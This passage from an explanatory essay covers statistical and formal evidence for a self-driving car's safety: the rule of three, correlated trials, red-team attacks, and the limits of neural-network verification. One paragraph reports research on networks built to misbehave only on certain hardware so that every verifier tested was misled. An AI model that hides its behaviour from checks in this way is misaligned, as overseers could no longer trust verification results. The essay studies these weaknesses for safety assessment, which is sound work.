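With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the probability of a clean record is about 5%. A car with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record even less often, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, setting the probability to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

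Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects not yet observed. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated in advance that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero observed events don't prove a drug harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. On the test track, someone likewise has to define a failure and install cameras that would record one.

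A failure rate of 0.1% is not very demanding, since a car that passes 20 crossings a day would still fail about once every 50 days. Supporting that rate takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or 250 hours at five minutes per trial. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take three million such trials, or 250,000 hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the car would need about 4,700 trials to support 0.1%.

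Trials that look independent are often correlated. Eight approaches to the same junction on the same afternoon share the same light, road surface and dummy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. If the car's failures were as strongly correlated, 3,000 trials in groups of eight would be equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 640, independent trials, and the bound would rise to nearly 0.5%.

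The count also has to restart whenever the engineers change the car. Suppose they test ten repaired versions, one after another, and each still fails 0.1% of the time. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one gets a clean record is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Reporting only the last version would make a lucky clean record look like evidence that the repair worked.

One car can't show that the training method is reliable, however many trials it completes. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten training runs collapsed, although only the random seed differed. The engineers should therefore train each of the five cars at least ten times and report every run. Even if all ten runs succeed, the method's true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

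Finally, having no failures doesn't show that the rules helped. If the label-trained car also completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the researchers need harder conditions or more trials to find out whether one car fails less often.

### Why the bound lapses

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the car will meet. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 took place in snow. For snow alone, the bound is about 10%. In a town where half of all crossings are snowy, the car could then have a failure rate of about 5%, which would still be consistent with no failures in the trials. If none of the trials took place in snow, they set no limit on failures there, however many took place on dry roads.

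Attackers pose a harder problem because they choose the scene. A failure rate averages over scenes, but an attacker needs only one in which the car fails. The attacks on Go programs showed that worst-case performance can be much worse than average performance.

So the experiment needs people trying to make the car fail. They should have the network's weights, the rules and the checker, and be allowed to use stickers, clothing and other props within agreed limits. They should also be able to see how the car responds and try again. An attack prepared for another car, or tried only once, will make this one look safer than it is. In the search for faulty repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt succeeded on 18.4% of tasks, compared with 28.5% for repeated attempts.

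Each of the five cars should face attackers with the same budget, and every new defence should be tested against a new attack. If the attackers find no failures in 500 hours, the researchers can report that, but they can't use the rule of three to convert it into a failure rate, because the attempts are not a random sample.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no amount of testing can do. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the property that researchers most often try to prove. Let x* be one particular picture, y the network's class for it, and f(x) the network's scores for a picture x. The property is:

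f(x)ᵧ ≥ f(x)ᵢ for every class i and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

A robustness proof shows that no picture within a distance ε of the original gets a different class. If distance is measured as the largest change to any pixel, a proof for the car might show that changing every pixel of this picture by up to 2/255 of its range can't change the class from "stop" to "go".

Most tools prove this by calculating ranges. Suppose the score for "stop" minus the score for "go" is 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is then between 0.5 and 1.1, which is always positive, so the car always stops. Over many layers the ranges become too wide, because the calculation leaves out how the quantities depend on one another. For a − a, it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. The tool then splits the region into smaller parts and treats each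 separately, which narrows the ranges but takes time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools still work this way. The regions are very small. In one set of problems from the competition, an indoor robot's camera may move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A moving car's camera travels much further than that between two frames, so a proof about one frame does not cover the next.

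Making a network provably robust also lowers its accuracy and takes more computing time. One network trained for provable robustness classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and a tool could prove that 66.0% were classified correctly and would remain so under changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove this robustness for 35.5%. With the smaller changes, 6.6% of the proofs were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. The largest network in the published list of problems had 138 million weights, compared with 7 billion in a vision model like DINOv3.

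The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to support a claimed violation with an example, though the winner did so only once.

A correct proof can also describe a different network from the one in use. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. Szász and colleagues built networks that detected such differences and misbehaved only on certain hardware or software, and every verifier the team tested was misled. *TorchLean* (2026) similarly warns that engineers may prove a property of one version of a network and install another.

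The more basic difficulty is that nobody can write a formula that describes every picture of a pedestrian. Engineers can prove that the car behaves consistently when a given picture changes slightly, but a person still has to say whether the picture shows a pedestrian.

Proofs are much more useful for the parts of the system that act on what the camera detects. The rule layer has only four possible inputs, so a program can check them all. Ladner and colleagues also include control problems with two to six inputs, where the property has to hold for every state within a bounded range. Engineers might similarly prove that the braking controller will stop the car in time from every speed and distance within a range, provided that the measured distance is right and their equations describe the car correctly. They would still have to test whether the car notices the pedestrian.

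### Claims that need less evidence

The design compares the rule-trained car with a label-trained one instead of requiring it to pass every test, which perhaps no system or human driver could do. If attackers beat both cars equally often, the rules haven't made the car robust, but they may well have replaced the labels.

The whole experiment is necessary only for the whole claim. Narrower claims need less:

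| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The rules supply information that labels would otherwise supply | Better concepts than the coin-toss car, over several runs |
| The rules can replace new labels on familiar roads | No more failures than the label-trained car in ordinary conditions, and a full account of human input |
| A rule layer helps under one particular change | The same network with and without the layer, tested under that change |
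| The car fails on at most 0.1% of crossings like those tested | 3,000 clean, independent trials |
| The car withstands a known attack | Repeated failure of that attack against the finished car |
| The rules made the car robust enough to train without new labels | The full experiment |

The digit experiments already support the first claim for addition, using only a standard set of images and an ordinary network. Testing the third claim doesn't require training without labels, so researchers can do it on existing cars.

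Cost is a more serious objection, but the engineers can limit it by working in stages. Auditing the checker takes little computation and may end the project before training starts. The engineers can run the five cars, the concept tests and most of the attacks in the simulator. A car needs 250 hours on a track only if it passes those tests.
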